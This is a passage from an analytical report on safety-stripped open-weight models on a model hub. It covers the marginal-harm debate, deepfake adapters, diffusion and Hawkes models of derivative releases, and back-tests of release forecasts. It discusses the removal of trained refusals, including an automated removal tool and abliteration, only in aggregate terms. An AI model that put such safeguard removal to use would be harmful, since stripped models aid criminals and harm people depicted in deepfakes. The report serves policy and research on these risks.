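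The four scores work differently for deepfake models. Many are adapters for an image generator that never had trained refusals, so they don't meet the definition of a safety-stripped model. They also don't need exceptional capability, since an ordinary home computer can produce a convincing picture. The number of models matters more than it did in the hacking example, because each deepfake adapter may have a different victim, while weak hacking models largely duplicate one another. An adapter with only ten downloads can seriously harm the person it depicts, so ranking these models by downloads would be a mistake.

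### The dispute over marginal harm

The marginal harm of a hosted derivative is the harm that occurs with the model freely available minus the harm that would have occurred anyway. Even clear evidence of misuse doesn't show how large that difference is. Suppose 1,000 people use a hosted stripped model for crime. If the hub had never carried it, 300 would have stripped a model themselves, 400 would have used an official model with weak safeguards, and 300 would have given up. If all 1,000 do equal harm, hosting is responsible for 30% of it.

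Critics of free hosting think the last group is large. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents without safeguards could help criminals with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to expanding their access. In Saxe's view, small savings at every stage could transform an attack even if no single stage had been an obstacle.

Defenders reply that determined actors could make their own stripped models, which is plausible because removing safeguards takes few resources. They also point to legitimate work such as security research. The removal tool's developer told NPR that keeping unrestricted models only for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute similarly calls preventing a concentration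 of power the clearest argument for open models in general. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have already spread these abilities too widely for limits on closed models to matter.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) offers a more testable version of the defence. Lambert had argued that if a model like Mythos had become freely downloadable in April, attacks would have increased but society would have been more or less fine. As evidence, he noted that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous. He adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a working browser exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit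 a malicious page.

The October wave can't settle the dispute. Defenders also disclose flaws, many of them using closed models, so a rise in disclosures may partly reflect successful defence. A month is also a short time to judge a new model's effects, because criminals need time to adopt it and victims may not notice an intrusion for weeks.

Both sides could be right about different models. Stripping a model adds little compliance if the official version already answers nearly everything, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's test. It adds much more if the official version refuses reliably, as most of the original Llama models did in the controlled test described earlier. But if a model has little capability, even a large gain in compliance may add only a little danger. Marginal harm should be greatest when somebody strips a capable model with strong refusals and makes it easy to install.

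Better criminal investigations would help most. When police seize a computer used in a crime, they could record whether it held an exact copy of a hosted stripped model, a privately modified model or an official release. If most offenders had copies from the hub, the claim that they would otherwise make their own would look weaker. It could still be true, because people take the easiest option available. If most had privately modified models, that would be stronger evidence for the defenders.

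Researchers could test that claim more directly by studying removals. After a hub takes down a popular stripped model and its copies, they could check whether new malicious applications and forum recommendations decline, compared with those for similar models that stayed up. If users switch to another model, the total across all models won't fall. A lasting decline in that total would suggest that some people gave up.

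A randomised trial could measure how much a stripped model helps with misuse. Researchers would give volunteers of similar skill a harmless stand-in for a criminal task, such as attacking a test network. One group would use an ordinary search engine, another the official open model, and a third its stripped derivative. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much help stripping adds beyond the official model. A matching trial with defensive tasks could test the claim that security researchers need stripped models. If the official model worked just as well for them, that argument for hosting stripped models would be much weaker.

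## Fitting network diffusion models to derivative releases

Fitting a network diffusion model to a hub means choosing parameters so that the model reproduces the derivatives people published. How well this can work depends on the shape of the lineage graph. If nearly every derivative is made directly from an official model, there is little spread between derivatives for the diffusion model to capture.

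### Broadcasts and chains

Two families of the same size can grow in opposite ways. In a broadcast, one model is the parent of all the others. In viral growth, each model has only a few children, and the family becomes large over many generations. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that places trees between these extremes. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of nodes in a tree, counted in links:

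structural virality = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Six models form 15 pairs, and the score is the average distance between the models in each pair. If one model is the parent of the other five (a pure broadcast), five pairs are one link apart and ten are two links apart, so the score is 25/15, or 1.67. If the six form a single chain, the distances add up to 35 and the score is 2.33. The gap between the two scores grows with the number of models. For 147 models, the size of IBM's Granite 3.1 family, a pure broadcast would score 1.99 and a single chain 49.3.

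Laufer and colleagues calculated this score for the hub's families. Many had low scores, which means they are mostly broadcasts. There was also considerable branching, and some models were nearly 40 generations below the top of their family.

Their counts of parent-child links show that most fine-tunes are made directly from a model at the top of its family. These account for 150,150 of the 191,072 fine-tuning links, or 79%. The other 40,922 start from a model that is itself a fine-tune. Of all links, 16% lead to second-generation fine-tunes and only 6% lead any deeper. The data also contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tune has roughly 1,250 siblings. A few enormous families dominate that average, as one would expect from broadcasts.

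Structural virality ignores which node came first, which is a weakness for lineage graphs. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the starting node. The invented Larch family shows why this helps. If the graph keeps only the first-listed parent of the merge Larch-Mix, which is Larch-Clinic, the six models form a single line with Larch near the middle. The family's structural virality is then 2.33, the highest possible for six models, although no model is more than three links from Larch. Listing the other parent first would lower it to 2.07.

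The score also counts models instead of people. A developer who retrains a model every week and uploads each version as a fine-tune of the last creates a very deep chain without influencing anyone else. Some of the lines of nearly 40 generations could have arisen this way. A researcher could check this by separating links within one account from links between accounts.

The S-curves of the ten largest families can't replace this analysis. In Goel and colleagues' sample of Twitter posts, the least and most viral posts had almost identical growth curves. A company's release can produce an S-curve without contagion if developers notice it slowly at first, then in large numbers, and then move on.

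### A curve borrowed from citations

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* models how many fine-tunes a base model has gained by a given month. Its formula comes from Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, who modelled how scientific papers collect citations. They assumed that a paper attracts more citations if it already has many, that its novelty fades with age, and that some papers are more appealing than others. Applied to fine-tunes, these assumptions give a growth rate of

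dc/dt = λ(c + m) p(t)

Here *c* is the number of fine-tunes so far, λ is the base model's appeal (its "relative fitness"), and p(t) describes how attention to the model rises and then fades. The constant *m* gives a new model some visibility, without which it could never get its first fine-tune.

Dividing both sides by c + m and adding up the growth since release gives

ln((c + m)/m) = λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)

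Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here gives the share of all the attention that has arrived by time *t*. Solving for *c* gives the curve itself:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

The parameter μ sets the timing, since half of the attention has arrived by time exp(μ), and σ sets how widely the attention is spread out. Over time, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches a ceiling of m(exp(λ) − 1), which depends only on λ and m.

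The hub version uses m = 1 and measures time in months. Suppose μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, so half the attention arrives within about four and a half months. The table compares two base models that differ only in λ.

| Months since release | Fine-tunes if λ = 5 | Fine-tunes if λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 21 | 39 |
| 12 | 65 | 151 |
| Ceiling | 147 | 402 |

For the first model, Φ is 0.067 after one month, so the expected number of fine-tunes is exp(5 × 0.067) − 1, or about 0.4. Nobody could tell the two models apart at that stage, yet one ends up with almost three times as many fine-tunes. It is similarly hard to predict early on which papers will be highly cited. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) examined the citation histories of 4,669 physics papers and found no distinctive early pattern in those that eventually became highly cited.

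The choice of m = 1 affects the shape of the predicted growth curve. Wang and colleagues used m = 30, roughly the number of references in a paper, and reported that their results did not depend on it. Fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent, so the hub study used m = 1 to make the result a plain count. A small *m* makes early growth slower and later growth steeper, because the number of existing fine-tunes drives growth from the first one onward. With m = 30, the same ceiling of 147 and the same timing, the first model would have about 60 fine-tunes after six months instead of 21. Refitting μ and σ could offset part of this difference, but it would change what the fitted values mean.

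### What the fitted values show

The hub study reports that the curve fits most base models reasonably well, but the results in its table of the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes are less encouraging.

For ten of the 50 models, the fitting failed and left the values λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. These values would imply a ceiling of 0.65 fine-tunes per model, even though the ten are among the most fine-tuned models on the hub. The study attributes the failures to irregular growth. Short histories probably contributed too, since all ten models came out in the second half of 2024, shortly before the study appeared.

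Another ten have λ above 30,000. OpenAI's speech-recognition model whisper-large-v3 has a λ of about 528,000, which implies a ceiling with more than 229,000 digits. Values like these can arise when growth has not yet levelled off, because the data then cover only the early part of the curve. The program can fit that part almost equally well with an enormous ceiling far in the future. The curve might still fit the past data adequately, but λ no longer measures a model's appeal.

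Even some ordinary-looking values give implausible results. For Google's gemma-2b, the table lists a λ of 20.8, a μ of almost zero and a σ of 4.8. With time in months, the formula then gives about 1.9 million fine-tunes after a year, but the study's entire download dataset covered only 714,018 models. The table may use a different time scale from the text, or it may contain an error. Either way, the values aren't safe to reuse without refitting the curve.

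A few dozen base models attract the bulk of fine-tunes, and most of the others have too few to determine three parameters, which limits how much a better fitting method could achieve. Safety-stripped derivatives are rarer still, so a base model with three of them would provide only as many data points as there are parameters to fit.

The curve also depends only on each fine-tune's date and base model, not on the links between derivatives. A family with 100 direct children therefore gets the same curve as one with a chain of 100 generations if the dates match. The curve describes growth in the total number of derivatives, so it is hardly a network diffusion model.

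### Branching processes

A branching process does use the links. Each model has a random number of children, each child has children of its own in the same way, and the key parameter is the average number per model, *R*. One starting model leads to R children on average, R² grandchildren and so on. If R is below 1, every line eventually dies out, and the expected size of the whole family, including the starting model, is

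1 / (1 − R)

If R is above 1, a family can keep growing without any new arrivals.

For ordinary fine-tunes on the hub, the counts by Laufer and colleagues give R = 40,922 / 191,072, or about 0.21. At that rate, 100 fine-tunes made directly from top-level models lead to about 127 fine-tunes in total. Most fine-tunes therefore come from people who start with the original model.

However, a ratio calculated this way from a snapshot can never exceed 1, even if a family is growing fast. Suppose one fine-tune has two children, each of those has two, and so on until there are five generations. The family has 31 fine-tunes, of which 30 are children of other fine-tunes, so the ratio is 0.97. The true R is 2, but the 16 newest models have not had time to have children. A ratio of 0.21 is still far enough below 1 to suggest that most lines die out. A careful study would count only the children each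 model gained within a fixed period, such as six months, and would leave out models younger than that.

A single average ratio can't explain the deepest lineages either. With R fixed at 0.21, the expected number of fine-tunes would fall below one by the ninth generation. The observed lineages of nearly 40 generations may include other kinds of link, but adapters and quantized copies seldom have children, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The ratio also rises with depth, from 0.20 children per first-generation fine-tune to 0.27 per later one. A fitted process would need to let some models or accounts produce far more derivatives than others.

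### A two-type example for stripped models

A diffusion model of safety-stripped releases needs at least two types of node, because a quantized copy behaves differently from the model it came from. The totals from 10a Labs give 2.35 copies and about 0.16 merges per original. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that copies have no derivatives of their own and that merges lead to copies and further merges at the same rate as originals do.

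| Starting from 100 originals | Originals and merges | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 100 | 235 |
| Merges made from them | 16 | 38 |
| Merges made from those merges | 2.6 | 6 |
| All later generations | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 119 | 280 |

The 235 copies produce no further derivatives. Only the 16 merges can, so R is 0.16 and the process would soon die out without new originals. It continues on the hub because producers keep stripping new official models. In this example, preventing every merge would reduce the number of originals and merges from 119 to 100, while halving the arrival of originals would halve the numbers of originals, merges and copies.

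The numbers are rough. The copies include copies of merges, so the table counts some of them twice. Dividing the numbers of copies and merges by the combined number of originals and merges gives 2.03 copies and 0.14 merges per model, which implies a total of 116 models and 235 copies for every 100 originals.

A larger uncertainty is that some "originals" may descend from other stripped models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Larch-Unbound to make it even more compliant could publish a model that 10a Labs would class as an original. If a fifth of the originals had stripped parents, R would rise to about 0.31, and the lines would still die out, but more slowly. 10a Labs' published totals don't include the parent links between originals that would resolve this.

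### Independent cascades

Unlike a branching process, an independent cascade model specifies who can copy whom. It links people or accounts in a network and assigns each link a probability. When an account adopts something, it has one chance to pass it to each neighbour that has not yet adopted it, and succeeds with that link's probability. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos used such models in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* to study which people a marketer should persuade first.

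If *k* neighbours adopt a model and each has a probability *p* of passing it on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a redistributor follows three producers, and each has a 10% chance of prompting a copy, the probability that the redistributor makes a copy is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

On a hub, the cascade would spread between accounts that watch one another's releases. The lineage graph is a different network that records some of what the cascade produced. If a producer strips Larch after seeing a rival strip another company's model, the rival influenced the producer, but the graph shows only a link from Larch to the new derivative. Fitting a cascade would require data on who follows whom, or at least on who has repeatedly copied whose work.

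### Epidemic models

Epidemic models divide a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. In the simplest version, everybody can meet everybody else:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

*S*, *I* and *R* are the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people, so *R* here does not mean average offspring. *N* is the total population, β is the rate at which contacts pass on the infection, and γ is the recovery rate. On a hub, the susceptible group would be developers who might make a stripped derivative, the infectious group would be those whose recent releases encourage others, and the recovered group would be those who have lost interest.

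A close relative is the Bass model of product adoption. As *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) sets out, the adoption rate among people who have not yet adopted is

h(t) = p + qF(t)

where F(t) is the share who have already adopted, *p* captures people who act on their own, and *q* captures imitation. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per month, new adopters join at a rate of 2% a month at first and 22% once half the population has adopted. To fit this to a hub, a team would need to estimate how many potential adopters there are, and no page on the hub lists them.

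The structure of the network matters as much as how infectious each post is. Goel and colleagues simulated contagion among 25 million people and compared the results with their Twitter data. When contacts were spread evenly at random and every post was equally infectious, the simulated cascades were all of similar size, while the real ones varied enormously. The simulations matched the data much better when a few accounts had huge followings. *T-RECS* (2021), which reran the simulations, reports that with one choice of parameters, about one post in a thousand became popular, and the popular ones had an average structural virality of about 3.7. Even with these large accounts, the simulations did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes on Twitter. A diffusion model of releases on an open hub would face a similar test, because one large redistributor reaches far more people than a typical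 hobbyist.

### Hawkes processes

Derivatives tend to arrive in bursts, which smooth epidemic curves handle badly. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) recommends Hawkes processes for bursty online sharing. In a Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the chance of another. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) gives the general equation, and a common version is

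rate(t) = b + Σ a·exp(−d(t − tᵢ)), added up over all earlier events *i*

The background rate *b* covers releases that would happen regardless of earlier ones. Each release at time tᵢ raises the rate by *a*, and this effect decays at rate *d*. One release therefore triggers *a*/*d* further releases on average, which corresponds to the reproduction number R in a branching process.

Suppose a family's background rate is 0.5 stripped derivatives a day, with a = 0.2 and d = 0.5. If one derivative appeared yesterday and one the day before, today's rate is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.70 a day. Each release triggers 0.4 others on average, so the long-run rate is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83 a day. Earlier releases trigger 40% of these derivatives.

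The basic network diffusion model needs only release dates, which the hub supplies. Researchers have fitted such models to cascades of posts on Twitter and Reddit, as *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) describes.

The background rate of releases on a hub changes over time. When a company releases a popular model, a dozen producers may strip it in the same week without looking at one another's work, and a Hawkes process with a constant background rate would attribute much of that burst to imitation. The modeled background rate should therefore jump when a base model comes out and then decline, and it should also rise when a new removal tool appears. If including imitation still improves the fit with this varying rate, the evidence for imitation is much stronger.

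### What the graph leaves out

The lineage graph records derivations but not the developers who saw a model and derived nothing from it, so it is not enough to calculate the probability of transmission.

Larch-Unbound has two children, a quantized copy and a merge. If 40 developers looked at its page, 5% of them built on it. If 4,000 did, the figure is 0.05%. The graph is identical in both cases, because it shows only the product of the two unknowns:

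children per model = developers who see it × probability that each one builds on it

This matters a great deal for predicting the effect of a change, though it may not matter for extending a stable trend. Suppose the hub hid Larch-Unbound from its search results. If the model's two children came from among 4,000 casual visitors, most of whom found it by searching, hiding it could prevent nearly all further derivatives. If they came from among 40 regulars who follow the producer, hiding it would have little effect. A cascade fitted to the graph alone can't distinguish these cases.

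Goel and colleagues had better data from Twitter, where they knew whom each user followed and could list the people likely to have seen a post. In about 95% of cases, they also correctly inferred which earlier post had prompted a repost. A hub's declared parent is weaker evidence of influence because it identifies only the weights somebody used, and that person may have learned of the model from a forum, a friend or another derivative.

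Internal records could fill part of the gap. The download logs behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* can be separated by user. If the hub matched those downloads to later uploads by the same accounts, researchers could count the people who downloaded a stripped model and published nothing. They would still miss anyone who viewed the page without downloading, and anyone who got the files elsewhere.

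The hub could get more convincing evidence from an experiment that randomly varies which ordinary models it recommends and compares how many derivatives each one gains. This would measure the effect of visibility without promoting any stripped model, though makers of stripped derivatives may respond differently to visibility.

### Attempts on hubs and package registries

A search found no study that fits a branching, cascade, epidemic or Hawkes model to a hub's lineage links. This gap is less surprising because *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models for AI technologies of any kind. Its examples concern patents, companies and a university.

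The closest attempt on hub data is *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team fitted a Bass model to the daily likes of 12 official language models while they were trending, and the Bass model had the largest errors of the five methods compared. The data contain no lineage links, and liking a model takes far less effort than making a derivative. The "diffusion" in the title refers to the team's own method, which is the same class of model as image generators.

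*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) follows lineage links but counts derivatives without modelling their spread. It starts from 16,977 hub models that a security database had flagged for threats such as hidden malicious code. These models had only 419 fine-tuned derivatives, about 2.5 for every 100, but they appeared in more than 21,000 places in publicly available code. If stripped models follow a similar pattern, most of their spread happens in software that uses them, which a lineage graph can't record.

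Package registries, where programmers share reusable code, offer a longer record of dependencies. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) traced known security flaws through more than a million JavaScript packages and found at least one flaw in the dependency networks of 21.6% of them. A package that relies on a flawed one is exposed to the flaw, much as a quantized copy of a stripped model remains stripped. But this kind of tracing starts from dependencies that already exist, so it does not help predict whether anyone will create new ones.

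*A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) models each software project as a decision-maker choosing between technologies. It predicts the choice from the project's characteristics, its technical dependencies and its exposure to other developers' choices. The data include the options each project passed over, which a lineage graph lacks.

Researchers could adapt this approach to redistributors. Each time a redistributor published a copy, the researchers would list the stripped models available that week and record which one the redistributor chose. A regression could then estimate how much a model's age, size, producer and number of existing copies affected the choice. It could also forecast which of next month's stripped models redistributors will copy first, and researchers could check that forecast against the hub within weeks. It could not forecast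 the total number of copies, because it would not show how often redistributors decide to copy nothing.

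## Testing forecasts against later releases

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. A back-test checks for this by making a forecast using only information available on a past date, then comparing it with what happened. Published figures allow three rough back-tests for models on Hugging Face, and the results are poor.

### How a back-test works

The team picks a freeze date, such as 31 December 2024, and removes everything that appeared later from the lineage graph. It fits its forecasting model to the remaining data and forecasts, say, the number of new safety-stripped models in the next three months. Then it moves the freeze date forward three months and repeats these steps, because a single forecast can succeed or fail by luck.

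There is little data for testing forecasts, because the records behind 10a Labs' counts run only from January 2024 to early March 2026. If a team needs all of 2024 to fit its first forecast, four complete three-month windows remain for testing. Starting a window every month would produce more forecasts, but the windows would overlap, so one unusual month could throw off three of them. The team should count those three misses as one failure.

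Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. The constant-rate baseline assumes that stripped models will keep appearing at their recent average rate. The base-model popularity baseline divides an expected total among families according to their share of ordinary fine-tunes. If Qwen has 60% of ordinary fine-tunes on the freeze date and the team expects 300 stripped models, this baseline predicts 180 stripped Qwen models. A network diffusion model that fits past data well is still only useful for forecasting if it beats both baselines.

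A forecast should include a range as well as a single number. Interval coverage is the share of ranges that turn out to contain the true value, so 80% intervals should contain it about eight times in ten. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, because a forecaster whose intervals have 80% coverage will still get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time.

Coverage alone would also reward uselessly wide ranges. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for width. For an 80% interval, it is

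score = width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Lower scores are better. If 120 models appear, an interval of 100 to 110 scores 10 + 10 × 10, or 110, and an interval of 80 to 150 scores 70. If 105 appear, the scores are 10 and 70. With a factor of 10, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 80% interval they believe. Raising the top of the interval by one model adds one point for width, but removes ten points if the true value lies above the interval. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score only while the chance of exceeding it is more than 10%, and the top of an 80% interval should be the value with a 10% chance of being exceeded.

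### Information from after the freeze date

A back-test is invalid if the forecast uses information from after the freeze date. Removing models created after that date is not enough, because people may have edited the remaining records since then. Suppose a producer published a model in May and added a parent tag in September. A graph with a June freeze date, if built from today's tags, would include a link that was not added until September.

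*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared successive releases of language models and found that the model card had changed in 71% of cases and the base model in 13%. Many releases had their own repositories, so these figures don't measure how often people edit an existing page, but they suggest that descriptions change much more often than declared parents.

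The hub keeps an edit history for each repository, and *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) collected these histories and compared successive versions. A team could use the same records to read each card as it stood on the freeze date, but deleted repositories would still be missing. The growth curves that Laufer and colleagues drew for the ten largest families also leave out deleted models, because they rely on the creation dates of models that were still online when the data was collected.

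A related mistake is to measure a model's features and its success on the same day. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, uses data collected on 28 February 2026 and groups models by downloads and likes. Popular models in such data may have detailed model cards because good documentation attracts users, or because makers improve a card once a model has users. To forecast popularity, a team would need the card from the first week and the downloads from a later month.

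Download counts need particular care because the hub publishes current totals without their history. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files, which vary by software library. Library developers can propose changes to which files are counted, so a model's count could change even if its use does not.

Even a model's all-time download total can fall. A developer who recorded the totals daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell 10% between 8 and 13 June 2026, from 6.69 million to 6.00 million. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue and it was working on it. Forecasters should therefore save dated copies of the counts and treat a fall as a correction to earlier figures.

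Cleaning the data can also leak information. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) filtered unusual spikes out of download histories that Hugging Face supplied for several leading developers. If a filter uses the whole series at once, data from later months can affect whether it removes an earlier spike. A back-test would have to rerun the filter at each freeze date, using only the data available by then.

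### The forecast for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* used 20 days of download counts to predict that R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, or by early April.

A later count sets an upper limit on the true figure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave a total of 10.9 million on 17 September 2025, about 240 days after release. Apart from small corrections by the hub, the total on day 75 can't have been higher:

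1,300 million / 10.9 million ≈ 119

The forecast was therefore at least 119 times too high. Lambert and Brand report that R1 had reached 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, which is still less than 2% of the forecast.

The forecast was much too high even if downloads of R1's derivatives are included. In late January 2025, the Hugging Face user fdaudens counted over 5 million downloads of DeepSeek models, more than 4 million of them for some 700 community versions. If R1's derivatives had kept getting four times as many downloads as R1 itself, the combined total in September would have been about 55 million, and the forecast was 24 times that.

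A comparison with the rest of the hub should have raised doubts at the time. Lambert and Brand track roughly 1,500 leading open language models, which together had 339 million downloads in March 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads across the whole hub over five years, though by a stricter method.

The constant-rate baseline would have done far better. It multiplies the total on day 20 by 75/20, or 3.75. That total can't have exceeded 10.9 million either, so the baseline would have predicted at most 41 million for day 75. The true total on day 75 was at least as large as on day 20, so the prediction could have been too high by a factor of at most 3.75.

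The citation curve probably failed because 20 days of rapid growth reveal little about where growth will stop. The study reports that its download curves did not fit well overall but describes the fit for the DeepSeek models as reasonable. That fit covered only the first 20 days, so it couldn't test where growth would stop. The figure may also contain an error, which a test on later data would have exposed.

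A test on one model can't show how often the method fails. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides weekly download data from June 2020 to August 2025, so researchers could repeat the test on hundreds of models, using each model's first three weeks to forecast week 11.

### Monthly output after the automated tool

The second test concerns new original stripped models. Producers published about 89 a month before the automated removal tool appeared. A forecaster at the end of October 2025 who expected that rate to continue for 4.5 months would have predicted about 400 (89 × 4.5). At the reported rate of 338 a month, producers published about 1,520, or 3.8 times as many.

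Random variation can't explain the gap. If models appeared independently at a steady rate, an expected count of 400 would typically vary by about 20 either way, which gives an 80% interval of 374 to 426. The actual count was 1,094 above the top of that interval.

Allowing for growth would have improved the forecast, but not enough. If output had risen steadily to 138 a month by October 2025, with the same average of 89, extending the trend would have given a forecast of about 680.

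A forecast that assumed faster growth could have been nearly correct for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that the monthly number of uncensored models once doubled every 5.3 months. A curve with that doubling time and the same 22-month average predicts about 1,660 originals for the window, 9% too many. But it also implies more than 250 originals in October 2025 alone, while methods other than the new tool produced only about 106 in November, so anyone who checked the curve against the latest months would have rejected it.

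This window is also a biased choice because it starts exactly when the tool appeared. It shows how large an error can get, but not how often such errors occur. The constant-rate forecast might have worked reasonably well from most earlier dates, but 10a Labs' published averages are too coarse to check this.

Updating the forecast with one month of new data would have cut its error from a factor of 3.8 to 1.5. Producers published about 238 originals in November. A forecaster who extended that rate over the remaining 3.5 months would have predicted about 830, compared with a true figure of about 1,280.

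### The slowdown of 2025

*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, whose data end in early September 2025, linked the recent slowdown in production of safety-stripped models to fewer notable base models, and suggested that rising training costs were driving some developers out. Production surged two months after the data end.

The study did not predict that the slowdown would last, so it made no forecast to score. But a reader could easily have inferred from its explanation that training costs would stay high, notable releases would stay rare and the number of stripped models would level off. That inference no longer held once the new tool made existing base models much easier to modify, even though training costs had not changed.

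The explanation may also have been wrong for the period it covered. Lambert and Brand write that many Chinese organisations released very capable open models in the summer of 2025. Counting major releases each month, under a rule fixed in advance, would show whether they became scarcer. Without such a count, "fewer notable base models" is too vague to support a forecast, because a reader can decide afterwards which models were notable.

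### Shocks from outside the graph

In all three cases, the deciding factors were outside the data. R1's first 20 days reflected a major release with worldwide news coverage, and the download counts did not show how long the excitement would last. For stripped models, the decisive event was the release of a program on a different website. The lineage graph recorded the program's effects from November 2025 onward but contained no sign of it in October.

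Major releases can change the numbers just as fast. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen models had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025 and 153.6 million in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Stripped derivatives of a new family can't appear until its weights are released, and developers seldom announce release dates far ahead.

The hub's own decisions also cause shocks. When one redistributor's account disappeared with its 936 quantized copies, a forecast of copies published would have been unaffected, but a forecast of copies still online would immediately have been 13% too high. Forecasters have to specify which count they are predicting.

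Scenarios are the simplest way to handle such events. At the end of October 2025, a forecaster could have written down three: about 400 originals if nothing changed, about 500 if a major release added a burst of 100, and about 1,200 if a new tool immediately tripled output. Each scenario needs a probability and a rule for deciding afterwards whether it happened, because otherwise the forecaster can claim success whatever the result.

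A model that allows sudden rate changes does the same thing more formally. Suppose the rate is 89 a month, with a 1-in-22 chance each month that it triples. That chance is a rough guess based on one comparable event in the previous 22 months, the arrival of abliteration in 2024. The chance of a jump within 4.5 months is then about 18%, and the 80% interval runs from roughly 375 to 790.

| Forecast at the end of October 2025 | 80% interval | Score if 400 appear | Score if 1,520 appear |
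|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 374 to 426 | 52 | 10,992 |
| Constant rate with a possible jump | 375 to 790 | 415 | 7,715 |
| Very wide interval | 300 to 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

The jump model would still have missed, because the real jump was larger than a trebling and came at the start of the window. It would have scored better than the constant rate, but its interval is wider in quiet periods. With these numbers, its average score is better than the constant rate's if more than about one window in ten contains a jump like this one. The very wide interval does best in the last column, but few people would have chosen it without knowing the result.

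Both methods keep a forecaster from treating the current rate as more certain than it is, but neither predicts when the next tool will arrive. The estimated chance of a jump is also based on one or two past events, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### What early growth can predict

Research on social media is more encouraging about forecasts for individual items. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that had been reshared at least five times. From the first five reshares, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the model was right 79.5% of the time.

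Timing was the most useful predictor. A model using only timing, including how fast people viewed the photo, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for one using only the photo's content. Shallow cascades, in which most people reshared directly from the original post, were also more likely to keep growing. Predictions improved as cascades grew, so it was easier to tell whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten.

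Some of the Facebook findings probably apply to the hub. Publication dates are public, so a team can measure how fast the first copies of a safety-stripped model appear. Predictions on Facebook were over 80% accurate for photos from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public figures, and just under 70% accurate for photos from ordinary users. Most model families on the hub grow like posts from a popular page, with many derivatives made directly from one original.

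Cheng and colleagues also compared separate postings of the same photo. The number of reshares varied greatly, but early growth helped predict which posting would be reshared most. Several producers often strip the same base model, so a similar test could show whether early growth predicts whose version redistributors will copy most.

However, Facebook supplied the number of people who saw each photo, which outsiders can't get for models. Few stripped models may have enough copies for the same test. 10a Labs found 8,164 copies, enough for at most 1,632 originals to have five each, and the real number must be far lower because the copies are so unevenly distributed. The method also can't forecast the spread of a model that nobody has copied yet.

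The Facebook test was also easier than a real forecast because Cheng and colleagues trained and tested their model on different photos from the same month, June 2013. The test shows that the model works on new photos under unchanged conditions, but not that it would stay accurate after an event like the release of the automated tool.

Download data from the hub suggest that a model's early popularity is a useful but fallible guide to its later popularity. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at fixed ages, from 7 to 365 days, by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. But MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6. These are selected examples of official models, so they can't show how often early leaders keep their lead. The measure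 would still be a good baseline for forecasting a new model's popularity, because it compares models of similar size at the same age.

### Which forecasts deserve trust

Forecasts about stripped models have several possible targets, and the evidence for them differs widely.

| Target | Grade | Best starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Base families that people will modify | Plausible method, no published test | The previous quarter's shares |
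| Copies of a known original | Plausible method, no test on stripped models | The producer's past average, updated with early copies |
| Monthly totals | Tested in one unusual window, with a poor result | The recent rate, updated monthly, with room for jumps |
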